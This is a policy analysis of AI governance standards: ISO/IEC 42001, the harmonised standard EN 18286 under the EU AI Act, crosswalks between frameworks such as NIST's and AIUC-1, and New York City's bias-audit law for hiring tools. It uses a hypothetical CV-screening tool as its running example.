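Following ISO/IEC 42001 creates no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, partly because the Act regulates individual systems. Europe's standards bodies have still adopted the text, and Slovenia's published it in May 2026 (SIST, 2026). A buyer could easily mistake the European standard number for legal approval.

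Defenders of the standard reply that no fixed test would suit every AI system, and NIST made a similar argument for its framework. Even a test for hiring tools alone would need different CVs for nurses and engineers.

That is a good reason for leaving pass marks out of ISO/IEC 42001, but particular kinds of product could still have separate tests, and work on these has begun. ISO/IEC (2025) have drafted guidance on how to verify and validate AI systems, although guidance sets no requirements that a system could fail. The AIQI Consortium lists further drafts on measuring the performance of language systems, including how often they make things up.

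Defenders argue more convincingly that the process creates records other people can test. To get its certificate, the CV-screening company had to write down its limit, keep its test reports and record where its data came from. If the hospital obtained those records, it could see that the test set contained only software engineers. It could then run the tool on the CVs of a few hundred nurses it had already interviewed and compare the scores with its own judgement. A company without a management system might be unable to say which CVs it had used.

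The hospital is not entitled to see all these records, though. The company must give users the information it decides they need. The certifier sends its audit report to the company and keeps what it learns confidential. A large hospital group can insist on seeing the test reports before it signs a contract, but a small clinic may get only a copy of the certificate, and a rejected nurse will probably get nothing.

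ISO/IEC suggest combining the two kinds of evidence in a separate scheme, which could certify the product and use the management certificate to avoid repeating work. For example, the product certifier would test the tool on nurses' CVs and rely on the management audit for evidence that the company controls later changes. Someone would still need to choose the test and the pass mark.

### The missing evidence on practice

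No study seems to have examined whether organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 manage AI differently from others, or whether their systems do less harm. Most of the available material comes from firms that sell audits, advice or software. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, argue that a gap between policies and the records of running systems often makes AI compliance "largely document-driven rather than evidence-based". They base this on other literature and observed no certified companies. They are also promoting their own software, which is meant to close that gap.

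A study of ISO/IEC 42001 would probably find mixed results. The standard has the same structure as ISO 14001, the environmental standard, and neither sets limits on outcomes. As with ISO 14001, any benefit may therefore depend on how well an organisation puts the standard into practice.

The effects of certification would be easier to study in AI than in information security in one respect, because researchers would not have to wait for rare events such as breaches. They could send pairs of CVs, identical except for a career break or a name, to screening tools from certified and uncertified suppliers and compare the scores. Careful suppliers may be more likely to seek certification, so researchers would ideally test each tool before and after its supplier was certified. They would also need permission to test the tools, which suppliers with something to hide would be least likely to give.

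## EN 18286: the first standard with legal effect under the EU AI Act

Since 14 October 2026, EU law has presumed that a company following EN 18286, a European standard on quality management, meets the parts of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no special standing under the Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

The Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system and sell it or put it into use under their own name. Many of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including scoring loan applicants and screening CVs.

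### How a legal duty becomes a standard

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Article 10 requires the system's training and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people it is meant for. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about either phrase. The wording is deliberately vague because, since 1985, EU product laws have set broad requirements and left the technical detail to European standards.

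The Commission requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the Act was final, and issued an amended request in 2025. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries. Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, write the drafts. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then normally vote on the text.

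The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission described its checklist for this review in its reply of 12 February 2026 to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so the Commission is in effect asking for auditability. Requirements should also concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this last criterion badly because it covers both competence and resources. But Article 17 of the Act obliges providers to have a quality management system, and a standard on such systems can hardly avoid these subjects.

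In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts then in progress. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

### What the presumption settles

According to the Commission's reply, manufacturers that rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the law behind it. The European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST* clarifies that this presumption extends only to the legal requirements the standard covers.

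Suppose a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products already on sale, questions the company that sells the CV-screening tool. If the company designed its own quality management system, it has to explain how that system meets Article 17. If it follows EN 18286, it can cite the standard, and the authority has to find something wrong. For example, if the authority discovered that the company had skipped tests its own procedures required, the company would not be following the standard and would lose the presumption of conformity.

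Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the Ombudsman pointed out when she opened her inquiry that following one can, in practice, be the only way to demonstrate compliance. A small company that designs its own system also has to pay lawyers to defend it.

The presumption has less effect in private lawsuits than with regulators. In a case that the Court of Justice decided in 2016, James Elliott Construction had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked. The Court held that the harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law, but that the presumption attached to it did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit for use under the contract. A hospital suing the CV-screening company over a faulty tool could probably argue that the presumption does not bind the court in its case either.

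A system can comply fully with the Act and still be harmful. Legislators evidently expected this, because under Article 82 an authority that finds a compliant system putting people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must require the provider to deal with the risk.

### From public enquiry to citation

The draft of EN 18286 went out to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *prEN 18286*. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two organisations' technical boards had adopted two weeks earlier to finish the AI standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the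 national bodies could skip the formal vote.

CEN-CENELEC explained that the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, and would start on it straight after publication. Skipping the vote could therefore let a standard gain legal effect with faults that someone had already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

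EN 18286 seems not to have taken this shortcut. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a later catalogue entry, records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules, gives 12 July as the day of adoption. The June date may refer to the vote and the July date to a later formal step.

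The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was about three months after adoption and almost three years and five months after the first request.

### What Annex ZA covers

A harmonised standard normally ends with an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to satisfy. A provider can claim the presumption of conformity only for the requirements listed there. In EN 18286, the annex covers parts of Article 17 (quality management) and Article 11 (technical documentation).

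Article 17 lists 13 things that a provider's quality management system must include. The clause headings in the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), follow that list closely. The table pairs some of the listed items with clauses on the same subject and adds the question that each pair leaves open for the CV-screening tool.

| What Article 17 requires | Clause in the 2025 draft | Question left open |
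|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance | Does the tool comply? |
| Procedures for testing and validation | 8.4 Verification and validation | How accurate must the tool be? |
| Procedures for managing data | 8.5 Data management | Do the test CVs resemble those of real applicants? |
| A risk-management system | 8.1 Actions to address risks | How large a gap between men and women is acceptable? |
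| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 Post-market monitoring | Will anyone notice that nurses are losing out? |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 Reporting serious incidents | Did the provider recognise the incident as serious? |
| An accountability framework | 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities | Did the manager in charge make a good decision? |

Most of the questions in the last column fall under other articles of the Act, for which CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards. The draft's clause on data management is less than a page long, which is enough to require a procedure but not to specify how many CVs to test or whose.

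Under Article 11, the provider must prepare a technical file before the system goes on sale. The file must describe the system and show how it meets the Act. Here too, a management standard can ensure that someone writes the file and keeps it up to date, but not that the test results in it are good.

Suppose the CV-screening company follows EN 18286 in every detail, but it still tests each release on applications for software jobs, and the tool marks down nurses who have taken a career break. An authority could accept the company's quality management system and still find a breach of Article 10, because test data must suit the setting the provider intends the system for. The presumption from EN 18286 would not protect the company from that finding.

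CEN-CENELEC's draft of the standard defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so the company cannot pick a modest aim and then meet it. It has to identify the requirements that apply to its tool and plan how to meet each one. An auditor could fail a company that had never considered Article 10. But if the company had considered it and decided that software engineers were representative enough, the auditor would again have to argue about what "sufficiently" means.

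The standard's annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights a system may affect is "informative", meaning it contains no requirements. Not every provider needs the standard. For example, a bank that builds its own scoring model can meet most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

CEN-CENELEC's publicity describes EN 18286 in stronger terms than Annex ZA does. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything," but it also calls the standard one of the first building blocks and lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the subjects of the wider set.

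### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, which already had certifiers, could serve for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, although adopting it would have been quicker. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and that their management systems have different objectives.

ISO/IEC define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in a management system means the effect on the organisation's objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If the hospital accounts for 2% of the CV-screening company's sales, losing it would hardly threaten the company's objectives. But the tool rejected 218 of 800 suitable women who applied for nursing jobs, and the harm to them was serious regardless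 of how much the hospital paid.

The Commission overstates the contrast. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, although it does not require the organisation to give harm to outsiders more weight than its other aims. The Act has a weakness too, because Article 9 requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken its measures to be "judged to be acceptable", and in most cases the provider makes that judgement.

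The two differ more clearly in timing. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while it is still fixing known weaknesses. Under the Act, a system must comply when the provider puts it on the market, so a plan to collect some nurses' CVs next year would not be enough.

The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex showing which of its clauses correspond to those of the older ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard can reuse many of its procedures and records.

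### Who checks

In most cases, nobody outside the company checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale. Article 43 of the Act sorts systems into groups:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems for hiring, credit, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts | The provider |
| Annex III systems for biometrics, such as recognising faces | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards for the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
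| AI in products, such as medical devices, for which other EU laws already require outside assessment | Usually a notified body, under those laws |

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under EU law. It is independent of the provider, although the provider pays it.

The CV-screening company therefore assesses itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical file against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match the file. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in an EU database. The CE mark is the company's own statement, though an employer who sees it might think an official has tested the tool.

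A company gets the legal presumption by following EN 18286 and does not need a certificate. A certificate would not change the presumption, though a careful buyer might value the certification body's audit against the standard.

Legislators explained this choice in the Act's preamble. Professional certifiers had experience in product safety, where the risks are different, so the Act limits their role, at least initially. The argument has some merit, since an inexperienced notified body might have approved the CV tool after reading a tidy report about software engineers.

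False declarations can also be penalized. An authority can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and breaches of a provider's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Such sanctions are among the conditions that make self-declaration suitable, according to the American standards institute's primer. But somebody has to notice the fault first, as with the nurses.

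Outside checking of biometric systems will decrease once the Commission has cited a full set of harmonised standards. Until there are harmonised standards for requirements such as data and accuracy, a company that sells face-recognition software must have it assessed by a notified body. Once the full set is cited, the company may follow those standards and assess itself. EN 18286 alone does not allow self-assessment, because it covers too little of what Article 43 demands.

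### Late standards and new deadlines

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but no cited standard would have covered any of them by then. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, amended the Act to postpone these duties.

The preamble to the amending regulation attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to late standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The member states that voted for the delay therefore share responsibility for it with the standards bodies.

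Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products that fall under other EU safety laws has until August 2028. The duties remain much the same, and the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned.

EN 18286 gained legal effect more than 13 months before the duties it supports apply in hiring or lending, giving providers time to prepare. No authority has yet had to decide whether a company following the standard met Article 17, so there is no evidence of how strong the presumption is in practice.

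EN 18286 was the first standard to be cited, and no other appears to have followed by early December 2026, so providers have no presumption of conformity for risk management, dataset quality, logging, accuracy or cybersecurity. A planned standard on conducting conformity assessments is also outstanding. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but each must still pass the Commission's review before it has legal effect, a step that took three months for EN 18286.

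A provider has to meet the Act from December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which also create a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do this and preferred to fill the gaps with guidance. Guidance might help the CV-screening company choose its test data, but it would not give the company a presumption of conformity.

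The postponement was probably the least bad choice, since companies would otherwise have faced fines for failing tests that nobody had defined. But it creates an incentive to delay. Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that the Act will regulate, and those companies have now seen that late standards can delay the law. There is no evidence that anyone in the committee worked slowly on purpose, but its minutes are closed to the public, so it would be hard for an outsider to tell.

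### Secrecy and influence in the committee

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission had failed to make CEN and CENELEC more open. The complaint was against the Commission because the Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions and has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

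The campaigners' main objections were that the public could not find out who sat on JTC 21, who employed them or what they had said, and that big technology companies had too much influence over rules that affect fundamental rights.

Anjinho took up the case in September 2025. In her opening letter, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. One such choice is how large a gap in hiring scores to tolerate. The European Commission (2025) had partly conceded the point in January 2025, when it told Corporate Europe Observatory that including fundamental rights in a product-safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards.

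The Commission had also told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the James Elliott judgment, which requires the Commission to monitor their work in detail. The Commission answered that the quotation was incomplete and that it accepted its duty to monitor. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or write any of the text.

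The Commission largely confirmed the complaint about secrecy. CEN and CENELEC do not let working documents leave the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they represented. On the committee's online platform, even Commission officials can see which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer.

The Commission defended these rules partly on legal grounds. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the public interest required the release of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a draft is not yet part of EU law, that minutes and agendas are not either, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn income by selling copies of their standards. By the Commission's reasoning, however, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since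 its citation, so a rejected job applicant should be able to obtain the text on request, though not find out who had argued for or against a stricter clause.

The evidence on industry influence is thin on both sides. A March 2025 questionnaire found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, which counts against the claim that companies dominate by numbers. However, an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to disclose whom they work for. The count also does not measure who writes the drafts. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week on a standard will usually get more into the text than a volunteer who can attend one meeting a month.

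The Commission said that writing standards requires people who understand the technology, and that companies are the main users of standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good reason to let them take part, but their names and employers could still be published.

The committee does include other interests. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in all the working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs a group on inclusiveness and publishes its newsletter. EU grants help pay for this, but the trade unions' share averages €366,000 a year and covers standards of every kind, not just those for AI.

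CEN and CENELEC answered separately, in an annex to the Commission's reply. They pointed to the public enquiry and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

In April 2026, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the committee, but wrote that important issues remained. She noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had never decided whether the public interest might also require releasing minutes and participant lists.

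The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press CEN and CENELEC for more openness and made non-binding suggestions for doing so.

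The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 standardisation rules (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The European Parliament and the member states could use it to require the standards bodies to publish the names and employers of the people who write standards with legal effect.

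## Mapping overlapping AI standards onto one another

The company that sells the CV-screening tool could easily face several of these texts at once. Suppose it adds an AI agent (software that uses a model to take actions on its own) that emails applicants and books interviews. A hospital wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an American customer asks about NIST's framework, and the EU AI Act's duties for hiring systems apply from December 2027. Another customer wants a certificate to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. The company has only 40 employees, so it would like to collect one set of evidence and use it for all four.

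A company that follows more than one AI standard would probably start with a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen such tables for its AI framework, with a warning that NIST does not necessarily endorse the other document and that neither document necessarily covers everything in the other. One table, which Microsoft made and NIST hosts, matches NIST's MAP 5.1, on the likelihood and size of a system's impacts, to ISO/IEC 42001's clause on risk assessment and its guidance on impact assessments.

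The table has no column for how the matched provisions are related. This is a common fault, according to Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, a NIST guide to making crosswalks for cybersecurity and privacy. Two matched controls may be equivalent, they may only overlap, or one may be a precondition for the other. Readers have to open both documents to find out, so the table saves them only "a little time". Scarfone and colleagues want people who make crosswalks to state each table's purpose and label each relationship.

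### One taxonomy for three frameworks

A more ambitious attempt came out in August 2026. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, set out to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act. Dhiman, a technical program manager, extracted what each text says about matters such as roles, risk, controls and evidence, matched the results across the three, and sorted them into eight domains:

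- accountability
- risk and impact assessment
- data
- transparency and records
- human oversight
- accuracy and security
- monitoring after release
- suppliers

A company would keep one library of controls sorted by domain. Each control would link to the ISO clause, NIST subcategory and article of the Act behind it, and to the evidence.

Dhiman found that all three texts treat governance as continuous over a system's life, organise it around risk management, and expect documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. These five points are very general, so two auditors could accept all of them and still disagree about whether the CV-screening company should have tested its tool on nurses.

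Besides their legal force, the texts differ in what they govern. The Act governs individual systems, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management, and NIST's framework governs the work of managing risk. They also classify risk differently. The CV tool is high-risk under the Act because hiring is on a list, even if the company follows NIST's advice, measures the remaining risk and finds it small. Dhiman would have the company record both ratings and never average them. That is sensible, because the company might otherwise be tempted to use a low internal score as a reason to skip a legal duty.

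In one of the paper's two worked examples, a hypothetical lender uses the same model documentation, bias tests and decision logs for its certificate, its own risk management and the Act. According to the abstract, a company can satisfy all three texts "without duplicative effort", but Dhiman leaves it to future work to measure how much duplication the taxonomy removes and how many gaps it finds.

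Dhiman also expected European harmonised standards to provide the link that was missing between voluntary conformity and the law. EN 18286 has since become the first of these standards, but it does not cover risk management.

### Risk assessment in four texts

The wording on risk assessment shows how much a shared domain can conceal.

| | EU AI Act, Article 9 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's framework | AIUC-1 |
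|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose risk | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | The organisation's objectives, with a separate assessment of effects on people and society | Individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet | Mainly customers and users of the agent |
| Unit of assessment | One high-risk system | The organisation's management system | Whatever the organisation chooses | A named agent and the software around it |
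| Evidence | Risk analysis, and tests against limits fixed beforehand | Risk criteria, assessments and decisions | Documents of the organisation's choice | A list of risks with severity levels, internal test records, and outside tests every three months |
| What counts as failure | Missing a foreseeable risk, or releasing a system with an unacceptable one | Breaking a clause or the organisation's own rules | Nothing | Lacking mandatory evidence |

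Leone de Castris, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes risk to an organisation's objectives from harm to people in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, as the European Commission does, and adds that the two may call for different methods. Leone de Castris groups NIST's framework with ISO/IEC 42001, which is debatable because NIST tells organisations in MAP 1.1 to consider effects on individuals, society and the planet.

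AIUC-1 is the closest of the four to a product test. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reproduces the standard's July 2026 text. Under requirement C001, a vendor lists risks based on what its agent can do and where customers use it. The CV-screening company might rate biased scores as severe and a double-booked interview as minor. Under C002, the vendor tests the agent before release. Under C010 to C012, outside experts test at least every three months for harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, and other high-risk outputs on the company's own list.

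These tests add to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the auditor might never run the tool. However, the requirements do not specify how many biased scores make an agent fail. The company also writes the list, so if it overlooks career breaks, the testers may too.

### Matches that hide a difference

Microsoft's crosswalk matches MEASURE 2.11, NIST's subcategory on evaluating bias, to ISO/IEC 42001's advice on assessing effects on individuals and society, but not to its advice on verifying and validating a system. An employee who relied on the crosswalk could write that a scoring tool might disadvantage some women and mark both provisions as covered without ever comparing men's and women's scores. The matched ISO entries also come from Annex B, whose advice organisations do not have to follow.

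The word "should" can mean different things in different standards. AIUC-1 lists "shoulds" and "mays" under each requirement. *Define AI risk taxonomy*, myctrl.tools' copy of an earlier version of requirement C001, labels the requirement mandatory and the "shoulds" under it "core". A company that read those "shoulds" as advice, as in ISO standards, could fail to provide evidence that its auditor expects.

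The copy also suggests that vendors base their list of risks on existing taxonomies and gives Article 9 of the Act as an example, but Article 9 contains only a duty to find risks, not a taxonomy. The company could title its document "AI risk taxonomy, aligned with Article 9", show it to an AIUC-1 auditor, and still have missed every foreseeable risk to nurses. A customer reading that title might reasonably think somebody had checked the tool against EU law.

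### The arithmetic of upkeep

Mapping every pair of *n* frameworks takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, so five frameworks need 10, ten need 45 and twenty need 190. When a standards body revises one framework, somebody has to recheck the *n* − 1 crosswalks that include it. With ten frameworks, each revised every three years, that comes to about 30 rechecks a year.

In practice, the rechecking often happens late. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) compared the framework with the final draft of an ISO guide on AI risk. ISO published the guide that year, but the revised NIST crosswalk is dated August 2025. A NIST-hosted crosswalk from the same month still cites a draft of ISO's guidance on impact assessments, although ISO had published the final version in May. Microsoft's table still refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, almost three years after the standard was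 published. Once NIST finalises version 2.0 of its own framework, every table on its list will need rechecking.

AIUC-1 changes faster. In early 2026, AIUC merged E007, the requirement on approving system changes, into another requirement, so any crosswalk that cites E007 now refers to a requirement that no longer exists on its own. It also reworded C001 between the version that myctrl.tools copied and the July text.

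Some vendors advertise far more crosswalks than anyone could check by hand. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* advertises matches across 686 frameworks, or 234,955 pairs. It calls its matches between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act "candidate mappings", which fairly warns readers that they are unconfirmed. Another of the company's pages incorrectly places ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment in clause 8.2.1 instead of clause 8.4.

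### Mapping everything to one reference

The usual way to cut this work is to match every framework to a single reference catalogue. Ten frameworks then need ten crosswalks instead of 45, and a revision of one framework affects only one of them. But a revision of the catalogue affects all ten. If the ten frameworks change every three years as before and the catalogue changes once a year, about 13 crosswalks a year need rechecking. If it changes three times a year, the figure is about 33, which is worse than having no catalogue. A reference framework therefore has to be more stable than the texts it connects. (A small revision may affect only a few rows, so these figures count crosswalks and not hours.)

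The catalogue also loses detail. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) matches the Act to one large set of controls. Unlike Microsoft's table, it labels each relationship, as Scarfone and colleagues recommend, and scores its strength from 0 to 10. Some of the results are odd:

| What Article 9 requires | Matched control | Score |
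|---|---|---|
| Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Use decision-makers from diverse backgrounds | 8 |
| The same | Document the system's risks and potential impacts | 5 |
| Evaluate further risks found by monitoring the system after sale | Assess the risk of unauthorised access to the organisation's assets, or of their disruption or destruction | 5 |
| Test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Facilitate security, compliance and resilience assessments | 10 |

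The match in the last row loses the most. Fixing thresholds in advance is one of the few parts of Article 9 that two auditors could check and agree on, but the matched control does not mention thresholds. The CV-screening company could satisfy that control without setting a limit on the gap between men and women.

Errors also multiply when a reader uses the catalogue to map one framework onto another. The control on diverse decision-makers closely follows the wording of NIST's GOVERN 3.1. A reader who traced Article 9 through the catalogue to NIST could conclude that hiring a diverse team is most of what it takes to identify a system's dangers. A diverse team might well notice more of them, but it would still have to examine the system to find them.

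### Do more standards mean more box-ticking?

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber complains of "framework sprawl" and notes calls to consolidate compliance work. No study seems to have examined whether organisations that face more standards produce more empty paperwork. Several mechanisms could have that effect, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One risk is that companies write evidence vague enough to fit every framework. "The tool may disadvantage some applicants, and we monitor this risk" would suit all four. A specific sentence about nurses with career breaks would also suit them, so overlap makes vagueness convenient but not necessary. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies do this. The leaked Delve reports repeated the same text hundreds of times, but only within a single framework, SOC 2.

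There is better evidence that companies choose the easiest certificate, as with Britain's c:cure scheme and cheap SOC 2 reports. In each case, however, companies were shopping for a lenient audit against a single standard. Overlapping standards give companies more choice only if customers accept one in place of another.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser sees the same danger in AIUC-1. The vendor picks its auditor and decides what counts as an agent and which agent to certify. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them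 money because they would have to pay for losses caused by certified agents.

An article from the Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's staff look for gaps in a client's controls and help the client fix them, which usually takes four to eight weeks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier is not allowed to do this. A customer who treats the two certificates as equivalent would miss this difference.

A company might also pass an audit against a text that soon changes. One organisation claimed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft was out, and AIUC-1 changed at least twice in the first seven months of 2026. Certificates can therefore go out of date, but there is no evidence that companies respond by doing the paperwork and putting off the real work. Printing the standard's version on each certificate would solve part of the problem, and AIUC recommends that assurance records include the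 version.

Finally, too few auditors may be covering too many standards. A shortage of auditors hurt c:cure. In AI, Schellman audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, and advertises "the most complete suite" of AI certifications. BSI also works with both standards. An auditor who handles two standards for one client might rush or understand the client better. There seem to be no figures on workloads or missed faults for either standard.

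Of these mechanisms, only shopping for a lenient audit has much evidence behind it, and it does not depend on standards overlapping. If four AI standards were cut to one, the company could still choose the auditor least likely to ask about nurses.

### The case for reuse and competition

The same piece of good evidence can also legitimately support compliance with several texts. The company's report on its test of 2,000 CVs, which includes the date, the version and the five-point limit, is relevant to Article 9, ISO/IEC 42001's control on validation, MEASURE 2.11 and AIUC-1's C002. Suppose each text calls for 40 documents, of which 25 are the same for all four. The company would have to prepare 160 documents if it handled each text separately, but only 85 if it reused the common ones. It could spend the time it saved on testing the tool on nurses' CVs.

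Actual savings are harder to measure. Agent Certified, a vendor, estimates that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already have about 60% of the evidence they need for a high-risk system under the Act. A company cannot judge how much work is left from such a percentage, because the missing 40% may include the hardest tests.

When audits share evidence, any flaw in that evidence also affects all of them. If four auditors work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing that the test set contains only software engineers, the chance that at least one notices is 76%. If all four rely on one auditor's review of the test report, the chance is only 30%. AIUC warns that depending on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". Delve, which sold SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates as a package, may be an example from security compliance.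 If its accusers are right about the fake evidence, a customer who asked for both documents was hardly safer than one who asked for only one.

Competing standards can also try methods that established ones lack. Dhiman concedes that the three older frameworks only partly address AI agents, and AIUC-1 adds regular outside tests of an agent's behaviour. If those tests catch faults that management audits miss, ISO or the European standards bodies could adopt them. A single agreed standard would have made that experiment less likely.

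Somebody has to compare results to learn from the competition. AIUC is unusually well placed to do this because an insurer can see which certified agents lead to claims. If it published claims figures for both certified agents and similar uncertified ones, buyers would have the kind of outcome evidence that ISO/IEC 27001 still lacks. But the figures would miss harm that nobody claims for, such as the harm to the rejected nurses.

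## New York City's bias audits: a numerical test written into law

New York City prescribes how companies must measure bias in hiring software. Since 5 July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated tools to have an outside auditor compare how the tools treat men and women, and people of different races. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. A New York hospital that uses a CV-screening tool may have several duties under the law, but the company that sells the tool has none, because the city regulates employers and most vendors are based elsewhere.

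### What the employer must do

The City Council passed the law in 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also enforces it. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool only if it has had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one. Each violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per day.

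An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing or using the tool, does not work for the employer or the vendor, and has no financial interest in either. The employer still hires the auditor, as companies do for SOC 2.

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool selects. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool puts 60 of the men and 42 of the women through to an interview, the selection rates are 60% and 42%. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio, which for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 0.70. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The law does not require these calculations for age or disability.

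Two auditors given the same table of applicants will calculate the same ratio. In this respect, the law is far easier to audit against than ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, which let the organisation choose the metric.

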